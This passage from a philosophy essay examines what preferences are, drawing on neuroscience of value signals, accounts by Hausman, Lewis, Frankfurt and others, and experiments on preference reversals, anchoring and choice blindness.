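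Hayden and Niv also describe how an animal could learn to choose well without assigning values to its options. In actor-critic learning, one part of the system, the critic, estimates how much reward a situation as a whole will bring. When an action brings more than that, another part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions, and so always choose the third. This earns as much juice as possible, but the strengths don't show that two drops are better than one, or that the last two actions are equally good.

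This argument does not rule out reward. The critic adds up future rewards, so it needs a common scale for juice, effort and everything else, as Hayden and Niv partly concede. They deny that the brain must store a value for each option. Schroeder could agree, because his theory of desire needs only the reward signal.

Some psychologists have proposed, more radically, that the brain compares options without calculating the value of each. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) compares the brain to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two objects without showing what either weighs. According to one such theory, decision by sampling, a person judges an amount of money by counting how many remembered amounts it exceeds. Most sums people encounter are small, so an increase from £20 to £30 passes more remembered sums than an increase from £520 to £530.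 She will therefore behave as if extra money mattered less the more she had, although she has no scale of value for money.

The theory also fits the finding that people's valuations shift with the options they are shown. When people had to value a 50 per cent chance of £200 by choosing £40, £50, £60 or £70, the most popular answer was £60. When the options ran from £90 to £120, it was £100. Vlaev and colleagues add that steady choices don't count against the theory, because people who keep making the same comparisons will get the same results.

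### Where the predictions differ

| Test | If the brain computes a value for each option | If it does not | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the alternative to apple juice | Cells respond to apple juice as before, once they have adapted | Response depends on the alternative | Each side cites experiments in its favour |
| Combine two small offers the animal has never seen together | Activity matches that for one offer of the same total value | No reason to expect a match | Hayden and Niv knew of no such test in 2021 |
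| Make people choose something more often without making it worth more | Activity stays the same | Activity changes with the choices | Activity changes |
| Offer a choice between options learned in separate settings | People take the more valuable one | People take the one that was the better choice in its own setting | People tended to take the latter |

In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. When they later chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to take the one from the second pair, even though it could only lose them money. Simple learning of values can't explain this mistake, but a learner who recorded each outcome relative to the average for its pair would make it too. The result therefore counts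 against fixed values more than against values in general.

Hayden and Niv's version of the second test uses one kind of juice and compares two offers of 0.05 ml with one of 0.10 ml, so cells that tracked only volume would pass it. A more convincing version would combine different goods, such as a drop of grape juice and a few drops of apple.

The third test has a deeper problem. If merely drawing attention to a snack makes people choose it more often, someone who thinks the brain computes values can say that the snack has become more valuable to them. Experimenters infer value from choice, so they cannot independently show that people's choices changed while the snack's value to them stayed the same. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem.

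The dispute has continued. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes models in which the cell types found in monkeys are enough to produce choices. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that people have no universal scale of value and can compare options only by some narrower value, which may depend on their current goals. De Font-Reaulx relies on recent work by the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who argues that simple representations of expected value steer behaviour.

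### Would a value signal be the preference?

Suppose that cells in Anna's brain fire in proportion to the value of each drink. The firing is brief, but she prefers tea to coffee even when she is asleep, so the firing can't itself be her preference. A better candidate is whatever lasting condition of her brain makes tea produce a larger signal than coffee. The signal would then be one step by which her preference causes her choice. The firing rate alone would not show how much she valued the tea, because the cells adapt, so the same rate can correspond to a small value in one setting and a large one in another.

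If Hayden and Niv are right, realism about preferences is weakened less than one might expect. A preference is a ranking, so cells that signal only which of two drinks is better would be enough for a real preference between them. The actor that chooses the third action is a harder case for the realist, because nothing in it ranks two drops above one. Unless some other part of the animal ranks them, there may be no fact about which it prefers until it has to choose between them.

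Compulsions raise a different difficulty. De Font-Reaulx mentions compulsive doomscrolling, the habit of reading bad news on a phone for hours. Suppose Leo does this until two every morning. Each new headline gives him a small reward, but he hates the habit and has twice deleted the app. Schroeder would say that Leo wants the headlines, whatever he thinks of that desire. This seems right, but it is less clear that he *prefers* them to a night's sleep.

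As with Anna and the cake, recordings from Leo's brain could help. They might show that sleep has the higher value and that he scrolls from a learned tendency that no longer depends on value. In that case, he prefers sleep and fails to act on that preference. But if they showed a higher value for the phone at midnight and for sleep at noon, we would still not know which signal to call his preference. If a preference is supposed to take everything into account, each signal may be only part of it.

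De Font-Reaulx approaches such cases by asking what in people corresponds to reward. In reinforcement learning, reward both drives learning and defines the learner's goal. One view is that reward in people consists of inborn signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. These signals would be good for guiding learning, but if they also defined our goals, love and science would be only ways of getting more of them, and the best life would be one spent pressing a button that produced them.

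On a rival view, achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, is itself rewarding. Schroeder's theory is similar, since it allows almost anything a person can think of to drive the signal. De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably acquire such goals by learning, which already requires something to aim at.

A person's delight does not easily show which view is correct. Suppose a mathematician puts the value of her situation at 0.3 before she finds a proof and at 0.9 afterwards. Even if the proof's reward, r, is zero, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is a strong learning signal. The views differ about what happens if praise and money never come. Her estimate should gradually fall if she values proofs only because they lead to praise or money, but not if finishing a proof is itself rewarding. Some people work for decades without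 recognition, which seems to support the second view, although satisfying one's curiosity may be an inborn reward.

On De Font-Reaulx's own view, which he calls evidentialism, the mind learns from inborn reward signals but aims at something else, a hidden quantity he calls basic value. The signals are only evidence of basic value, just as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away something is. Reflection can also change the mind's estimate of basic value, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Leo's jolts of reward would be like an optical illusion, which he can learn to discount. Wentworth and Lorell also treat reward as evidence of what people value.

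The comparison works only if something makes Leo's estimates right or wrong. An object is at some actual distance from the eye, but de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man, Kurt, whose mind aims at holiness, and says we could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world were holy. He says that whether anything makes such estimates accurate is a further question. Without an answer, we cannot say that the headlines mislead Leo about what he values, since the estimate in their favour moves him at midnight. One possible standard is Leo's own considered judgement that he would rather sleep.

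## Preferences as judgements and commitments

When Anna is deciding whether to have tea or coffee, she usually thinks about the drinks, not about her brain or her past choices. Some philosophers take this as a clue to what a preference is. On their view, she prefers tea because she has judged it better or has committed herself to it.

### Hausman's definition

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, asks what could satisfy the axioms of economics and combine with beliefs to determine choices. His answer is a "total subjective comparative evaluation", meaning an agent's ranking of options by everything she considers relevant to choosing between them. He derives this from five axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity. Economists rely on the other three but seldom state them:

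- Context independence: whether Anna prefers one option to another does not depend on the setting or on what else is available.
- Stability: her preferences stay much the same over the period that an economist wants to explain.
- Choice determination: she never takes an option when she knows she could have one that she prefers.

Preferences are comparative because the axioms concern pairs of options, and subjective because people choose between options as they understand them. They are total because of choice determination. If Anna's preferences left out a moral scruple that sometimes changed what she bought, they would not determine her choices. So her preferences must include everything that influences her choices, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

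Hausman calls a preference ranking an evaluation because ranking everything completely and consistently would be a great intellectual achievement. He thinks the only plausible explanation for such a ranking would be that the person had weighed many competing considerations, though someone might manage it with "a remarkably finely tuned gut".

Hausman's notion of preference differs somewhat from the everyday one. People say they would prefer to stay at home but have promised to go out, whereas in Hausman's sense someone who keeps the promise prefers to go. A preference in his sense is also not a belief about one's own advantage. In his example, Abigail wants the Republicans to win the Senate, though she is sure the result will not affect her.

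Angner rejects Hausman's definition in *What Preferences Really Are*. In Hausman's summary, Angner argues that the leading post-war economists refused to explain where preferences come from, and that cognitive science has largely refuted the idea that people form them by weighing everything up. Angner's deeper objection is that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference. Physicists can work with electrons without defining "electron" in other terms, because they learn enough about how electrons behave from their theories. Similarly, economists may learn all they need to know about preferences from the axioms and how they use them. Angner still thinks that Hausman has supplied a useful model of the theory.

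Hausman replies that he never wanted economists to describe the weighing. He admits that some of his wording suggested otherwise, but by "evaluation" he means only a ranking that influences choices. A person may form that ranking on a whim and abandon it after thinking about it. Hausman still wants a definition, because it reminds economists to explain how preferences among actions depend on preferences among their consequences. This keeps their explanations from being trivial.

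This answers the charge that Hausman makes preferences too intellectual, but it gives up much of the idea that a preference is a judgement. A ranking that influences choices, whatever its source, is close to Guala's belief-dependent disposition. Angner's proposal may be enough for economists, but it leaves open whether anything in Anna satisfies the axioms.

### Could a preference be a belief about what is better?

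A bolder view is that preferring tea is the same as believing that tea is better. Preferences would then be true or false, and evidence could correct them. David Hume's followers deny this because they think beliefs alone never move anyone to act. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis defends Hume's view that "we are moved entirely by desire". His opponent describes a philosophy department choosing between a delightful old friend and an unpleasant man who is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for the unpleasant man because you believe appointing him would be good, so your belief seems to have moved you against your desires.

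Lewis turned the opponent's view into a precise thesis, which he called Desire as Belief. According to this thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good, with both desire and belief measured from 0 to 1. Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with two plausible requirements. The first is that people update their probabilities in the standard way when they learn something. The second, called invariance, is that learning that something is true should not change how much a person desires it.

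Suppose Anna hears that the office may change its coffee supplier. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will, and a 50% chance that a change would be good. A colleague who knows the manager then tells her that if the manager does make the change, it will not be a good one.

| Possibility | Before | After the colleague's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Change, and it would be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Change, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
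| No change, though it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No change, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before the remark, the probability that a change would be good is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if she learned that the change was going ahead. After the remark, the probability is 1/3, so according to Desire as Belief her desire for the change has strength 1/3. If she then learned that the change was going ahead, only the second row would remain, and both the probability that the change would be good and the strength of her desire would fall to 0. But Invariance requires the strength of her desire to stay at 1/3. Lewis concluded that Desire as Belief is false except in trivial cases.

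Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, accept the arithmetic but reject invariance in cases like this one. After the colleague's remark, news of the change is also news that the change is bad, so Anna should want it less. They also show that if her beliefs about ordinary facts are independent of her beliefs about values, learning an ordinary fact never makes Desire as Belief conflict with invariance. Lewis's proof therefore needs a correlation between what happens and what is good, and invariance is implausible when there is such a correlation. I think this diagnosis is right. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also thinks the proof is unsound, because it relies on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false.

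Another problem with the simple thesis is that your confidence that something is good doesn't measure how good you think it is. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both. The thesis then implies that you want to save both only slightly more than you want to save Ann alone. Most people would want to save both about twice as much.

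Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by replacing the probability that something is good with its expected goodness. If you are 90 per cent sure that saving one friend has a goodness of 1, 90 per cent sure that saving both has a goodness of 2, and otherwise expect 0, your desires should be 0.9 and 1.8. Broome thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept this view. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis, too, is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory if the content of claims about value can change.

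Hájek and Pettit (2004) had already used a similar idea in *Desire Beyond Belief* to answer Lewis's proof, which treats "a change would be good" as the same claim throughout. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", then what Anna claims when she calls a change good depends on her state of mind. When the colleague's remark alters that state, the claim can change too, so that its probability still equals the strength of her desire.

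Lewis anticipated this escape and thought it too easy, because such a claim need not be about objective goodness. The escape also makes disagreement puzzling. If Anna calls the change good and her manager calls it bad, each may only be reporting an attitude, so both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that such exchanges still have a point if people assume that they would share attitudes unless something had gone wrong in forming them.

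Even a successful version of the thesis would not show that preferences are beliefs. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, the thesis is about how a rational person's desires and beliefs should match, and two different states can match. Anna can believe that refusing cake is better and still want the cake more. She can also prefer tea while thinking it better only in that she prefers it. That belief is about her preference, so it could not be the preference itself.

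### What people do in saying "I value honesty"

Clara tells a friend that she values honesty, though she expects to lie to her manager tomorrow about a missed deadline. If "I value honesty" were a prediction of her behaviour, she would be contradicting herself. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) helps explain why she is not. Predicting whether she will lie and deciding whether to lie call for different reasons. Clara bases the prediction on evidence, such as how often she has lied before, and the decision on considerations for and against lying.

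In Hieronymi's example, a player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it on purpose. She expects to lose either way, but for different kinds of reasons. Prediction cannot take the place of decision. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you decide to go for a walk. Even if you believe them completely, you will not walk intentionally until you decide to.

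In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has made a mistake in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. "I value honesty" is more like the shopping list. If Clara lies tomorrow, she need not withdraw the remark, but she has fallen short of her own standard. Her friend could still come to doubt the remark if Clara lied constantly and never minded.

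Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) offers an account of how Clara knows what she values. It develops Gareth Evans's observation that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, not the state of her mind. Moran thinks many desires work similarly. Clara settles whether she wants to be honest by considering whether honesty is worth wanting. On this account, she has authority about her attitude because she is making up her mind, not because she can observe her mind better than other people can.

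He contrasts this with a patient who accepts her analyst's evidence that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. When she thinks about the parent's death, she finds nothing to be angry about. She knows about her anger from evidence, much as the analyst does, and cannot express it as her own view.

Moran's method works only for attitudes that respond to reasons. Clara may conclude that honesty is worth wanting and find that nothing else about her changes. People get hungry whether or not they have judged food to be worth wanting, and someone choosing between tea and coffee may just imagine how each would taste.

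### Desires that people stand behind

Leo hates his habit of reading bad news on his phone late at night, but he clearly wants to read the news. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people also have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt thought that the addict makes this desire more truly his own by endorsing it. On this view, Leo endorses his desire to sleep, and his desire to read the news moves him against his will.

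Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. Leo's wish to be free of his habit can conflict with the habit, but a third wish can conflict with that one, and being further up the chain gives a wish no special authority. Watson distinguished desiring from valuing, which he thought comes from judgements about what is worth doing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing anything good in doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, on which a judgement that something is good can lead to action without any prior desire.

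Watson later admitted that this was too simple. People can do something wholeheartedly because it is fun, with no regrets, while judging that something else would be better. Frankfurt came to think that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it and has no urge to change it. This stops the regress, but someone may also lack that urge because she is exhausted or has given up.

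Hausman would count the pull of the headlines as part of Leo's total ranking, because it influences what he does. If Leo knows that he could put the phone down but keeps reading, choice determination implies that he prefers to read. On an account of preference that followed Frankfurt or Watson, he would prefer to sleep. The two accounts can agree on all the facts about Leo and still disagree about what he prefers. A phone company needs Hausman's ranking to forecast Leo's use, but the other ranking is more useful to a friend deciding whether to hide the phone.

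### Constructivists and expressivists

Watson's distinction raises the question of what could make a value judgement correct. Constructivists answer that values depend on the attitudes of those who value things. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Sharon Street argues that something is a reason for Clara if this follows from her own evaluative attitudes together with the ordinary facts. Holding one of these attitudes can require holding others. Suppose someone says that she has conclusive reason to go to Rome at once and knows that she must buy a ticket to get there, but sees no reason to buy one. On Street's view, she does not really hold the judgement she has stated, so she has not made a mistake about Rome.

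Clara can therefore be wrong about her reasons if she overlooks what follows from her attitudes. Street accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, would have reason to do it.

Christine Korsgaard tries to avoid that consequence in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people find reasons in the roles they identify with, such as parent or teacher. They can question any one role, but they need some such identity in order to act for reasons at all. Korsgaard thinks they have this need because they are human, so they must value their own humanity and, to be consistent, everyone else's. Street doubts that simply valuing things commits anyone to particular values. The step from valuing my own humanity to valuing other people's seems especially weak, since needing reasons of my own does not obviously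 oblige me to care about yours.

Neither philosopher gives any support to the idea that preferences are only a modelling device. Street's theory needs facts about Clara's attitudes, because without them there would be nothing for her reasons to follow from. (Steiner starts instead with an outside interpreter.)

Expressivists also begin with attitudes, but their theory concerns what people are doing when they talk about value. According to Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998), someone who calls honesty good expresses a fairly stable attitude that she is inclined to protect from change. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard treats conclusions about what to do as plans, including plans for situations the planner will never face. On his view, two people who disagree about lying have conflicting plans, even if they agree on every fact about lying.

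When Clara says "I value honesty", she reports an attitude and, if she is sincere, usually expresses it too. When she says "Honesty is good", she only expresses it, according to expressivists. She can therefore add that honesty would still be good if she stopped caring about it, because she is expressing her present attitude towards that possibility. Adding this would make little sense if "good" meant "what I approve of".

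Hájek and Pettit think that expressivists cannot distinguish the two readings, because people call something good only when they believe that they approve of it. But someone who says that it is raining normally believes that she thinks so, and she is still talking about the weather. In any case, an expressivist needs Clara to have a real attitude for her words to express.

### Can Clara predict her choice while making it?

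Some philosophers hold that Clara cannot predict whether she will tell her lie while she is still deciding whether to tell it. If they are right, nobody can treat her own preferences as a mere device for predicting a choice while she is making it. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the weak thesis, someone choosing between options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend, she gives them no probabilities at all.

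Spohn's argument relies on a link between probabilities and betting. If someone thinks an event 60 per cent likely, she should pay up to 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it happens. Suppose Anna wants coffee today but would switch to tea for a gain of more than £4. A ticket on her taking tea costs £10 and returns £15. She buys it, takes the tea and gains £5. A second ticket costs £4 and returns £6. The ratio of price to prize is the same, but the gain is only £2, so she declines. Her decision to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds, so her bets cannot be used to measure how likely she thinks she is to take tea. Spohn infers that she has no probability for taking tea.

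Rabinowicz points out that this argument assumes Anna is certain she will take the tea once she has bought the first ticket. This means assuming that she can predict her own rational choice, which conflicts even with the weak thesis. Hájek adds in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that bets measure probability badly when they affect the event being bet on. He is confident he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

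Levi combines the bet and the choice. Anna wants coffee, and she can also buy a £10 ticket that returns £10 if she takes coffee. She should be as willing to take coffee with the ticket as without it. Levi infers that she must give coffee a probability of 1 and tea a probability of 0. He also thinks that an option she is sure not to take is not open to her. Only the best option would then be open, so the advice to choose the best could never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that she has probabilities for her options.

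Rabinowicz answers with the example of a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. She is willing to pull out and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will pull out, she is not willing to accelerate. Similarly, if Anna is not sure what she will drink, she can be willing to take coffee *and* the ticket without being willing to risk £10 on the ticket by itself. Levi's reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), restates the weak thesis to require only that every option remain a serious possibility. An option can remain a serious possibility even if its probability is 0.

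Levi also argues that a rational person who could predict her choices would have to be certain of choosing rationally, and so would regard only the best options as possible. Hájek replies that she may reasonably doubt her own rationality. Even if she doesn't, she may not yet have worked out which option is best.

Ordinary cases also count against the strong thesis. A diner who is still choosing a wine can think that he is more likely to order red than red followed by port, and least likely to order a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two job offers becomes more likely to accept one when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary. Gaps in probability would also spread to other events. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, then if he has no probability for his choice, he has none for her worrying.

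James Joyce argues that deliberators need beliefs about their own acts. Hájek draws on his work to argue that Anna has better evidence than an onlooker about what she will choose, because she can notice which way she is leaning. In some models, a person deliberates by adjusting the probabilities she assigns to her own acts. She repeatedly raises the probability of options that look better than her current average until she settles.

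Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. Huw Price, another defender, has suggested that deliberators may have such probabilities but don't use them to guide the decision. Hájek calls this a retreat, which seems fair, because the strong thesis was that deliberators have no such probabilities.

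Hieronymi's example of adopting a child makes it hard to defend even the claim that being certain what you will decide prevents you from deciding. In the example, your best friend is sure that you will decide to adopt, and you trust her so completely that you are sure too. You still haven't decided, because you do not yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them that way and decide, you have no reason to become less confident in her prediction.

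So Clara can predict her lie while deciding whether to tell it. But the two questions are still different. Evidence that she will lie is not a reason to lie, and she cannot leave the decision to the evidence. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (White 2020) adds a limit on how she may use the prediction. In White's example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence sooner or later. This expectation does not justify telling the secret now to impress a popular crowd. But he may tell it now if he would otherwise let it slip when it would do far more harm. Both plans rely on the same prediction, but only the first uses his weakness as an excuse to get something he should have gone without.

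This shows that a commitment does something for Clara that a forecast cannot. Her manager can also form beliefs about her commitment, and she can learn from those beliefs, so it does not follow that only Clara can know about it.

### Infants, animals and mistaken commitments

In 1980 the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer found that babies less than three days old changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their mother's voice instead of another woman's. We would naturally say that the babies preferred their mothers' voices, though they had not judged those voices better or committed themselves to anything. The same is true of Guala's hermit crabs.

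If every preference is a judgement or commitment, then babies and crabs have desires but no preferences. In his account of the will, Frankfurt similarly calls a creature that does not care which of its desires moves it a "wanton", and counts animals and very young children among them. But many adult preferences involve no more reflection than a baby's desires. If Anna has always liked tea better and has never thought about why, a defender of this view could deny that she prefers it only by giving up the ordinary meaning of "prefer". Hausman's weaker notion of an evaluation could include the baby, but only because it does not require a judgement.

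Adults who do reflect can be wrong about what they are committed to. Suppose Clara sincerely says that honesty matters more to her than promotion. The first time the two conflict, she lies, feels fine about it and never thinks of it again. She may have abandoned the commitment or never had it, and her sincerity does not settle which. Experiments on "choice blindness", in which people defend choices they did not make, give further reason to be cautious about self-reports.

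We would settle this by finding out whether Clara had told the truth before when it was against her interests, whether a lapse troubled her once she noticed it, and whether she tried to put it right. These are dispositions of the kind Schwitzgebel describes, so the commitment view relies on the dispositional one. But it adds that some of these dispositions are ways of holding oneself to a standard. An observer could detect them from Clara's apologies and corrections, but not from a count of her lies alone.

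## Whether preferences exist before anyone elicits them

It makes sense to look for signs of what Clara is committed to only if she was committed to something before anyone looked. Most realists expect preferences in general to exist before anyone looks for them, so they would say Anna preferred tea before her colleague started counting. Many psychologists think instead that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

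Suppose a shopkeeper asks Anna to name the most she would pay for a tin of unfamiliar tea, and she says £6. Before he asked, she could have been in any of four conditions, and we would expect different answers to other questions depending on which one she was in.

| Before the question, Anna had | If he asks the same way again | If he asks in a different way | If he mentions an irrelevant number first |
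|---|---|---|---|
| One settled preference | Same answer, apart from slips | Same answer, apart from slips | No lasting effect |
| A vague preference (any price from £4 to £9 seems fair) | Any answer in the range | Any answer in the range | Answer moves within the range |
| Several preferences that depend on context | Same answer | Different answer, in a predictable direction | Answer moves if such numbers are part of the context |
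| No preference | Any answer, unless she remembers her first one | Any answer | Answer can move a long way |

If Anna's preference is vague, she will still refuse to pay £20. If she has no preference at all, she might agree to pay it if asked the right question.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

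About an hour later, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 per cent of the students never made it.

Indifference does not explain this, because students who reversed reported preferences as strong as those of students who did not. Random slips do not explain it either. If a fraction p of the students really prefer the safe bet, and everyone is equally likely to slip, the observed frequencies would require p × (1 − p) to be about 0.29, but it can never be more than 0.25.

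Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of a long shot. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, produced fewer reversals but supported this explanation. The relative size of the two prizes affected only the students' prices, and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

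In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after careful instructions and three rounds of answers. Eleven still made the predicted reversal at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic made available the transcript of an interview with a student who three times chose a safe bet paying 400 points over a long shot paying 1,600. He priced the safe bet at 400 every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550.

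His final answers are circular. He prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but he values the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400, and he presumably prefers more points to fewer. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, exchange it for the safe bet and buy that back for 400, gaining 150 points each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students and pointed out such inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused. One student said of his two methods, "they're sound enough. I wouldn't change them."

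Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments that they describe in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted and even seemed to become more common when the students had a financial incentive, although economists dispute whether the usual way of counting reversals supports that conclusion.

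People may still have had preferences about the bets despite these results. The student in the transcript was very consistent as long as the question stayed the same. Either he had two preferences, one for comparing bets and one for selling them, or he had a single preference and was bad at turning it into a price. The six students who quickly changed their answers probably thought they had made a mistake, while the two who refused seem more likely to have had preferences that depended on the question.

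### Arbitrary prices that fit together

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars, and then asked for the most they would pay. Any answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than an average one.

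The students may have been unsure what the products were like. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, a second group whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear more sounds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the third group. People asked for more to hear longer sounds (28, 49 and 66 cents for 10, 30 and 60 seconds), and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

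Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If someone would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine, an arbitrary number can determine whether she agrees to pay $25. Once she agrees, she treats that choice as a precedent and will pay more than $25 for a better wine. If she remembers her choices and keeps later ones consistent with them, she may satisfy the axioms of utility theory even though her first choice did not come from a settled preference. The coherence of her later choices is therefore no evidence about what she preferred before the first one.

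In another of their experiments, ninety students said how much they would have to be paid to listen to sounds that lasted up to ten minutes. Those with higher social security numbers asked for more ($5.76 against $3.55 on average), but they did not rank the sound as more annoying when comparing it with other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. The number seems to have changed how students converted annoyance into money but not how annoying they found the sound, so a realist can say that they had a ranking of experiences but no exact price for them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* goes further, reporting three studies in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

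Later evidence is mixed. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the first noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2013) and found an effect about half as large, which could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.253). Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that this was not a failure to replicate. Nearly half the prices in the new experiment were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to reduce them. The data were also consistent with an effect larger than the original.

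*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 estimates of how an initial number affects all kinds of judgements, and finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. But the effect seems to be smaller, or absent, when the number is random or when people have money at stake. Those cases are the most relevant here, because a number that someone knows to be random gives her no information about what a product is worth. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) also notes that results have been less consistent for preferences than for factual estimates. In one large experiment, people rolled a ten-sided die to generate a price, and that price had no detectable effect on how much they asked for a bottle of wine.

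Suggested amounts can still affect real payments. *Anchoring in Payment* reports sixteen field studies with 21,997 people who could pay what they wanted. Low suggestions influenced payments more than high ones, but several changes that should have strengthened the effect made no difference. Overall, the evidence suggests that many people have a range of acceptable prices, and that threefold differences like the one for the keyboard are not typical. This fits having vague preferences better than having no preferences.

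### Defending a choice one did not make

People often explain their choices as if they were reporting a preference they already had. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested these explanations with 120 people, who saw fifteen pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive woman in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

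Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of 354 such trials. Even when Johansson and colleagues counted every later sign of detection, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Participants explained the switched choices as confidently, and in as much detail, as the choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted woman had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original photograph, for example saying they had chosen a woman for her smile when the one in front of them looked solemn.

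The experiment undermines the idea that a sincere explanation reveals the preference behind a choice, since people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. It cannot show that participants had no preference when they chose, because the switch came after the choice. The remark about the smile suggests that at least one of them did have a preference.

Participants may also have noticed more than they said. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that people's pupils widened on trials with a switch, whether or not they reported it. In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Some people probably suspected a switch and were reluctant to contradict the experimenter. If so, they knew their own preferences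 better than the original figures suggest, but their explanations were even less trustworthy, because they were defending a choice they suspected was not theirs.

### Does experience uncover stable preferences?

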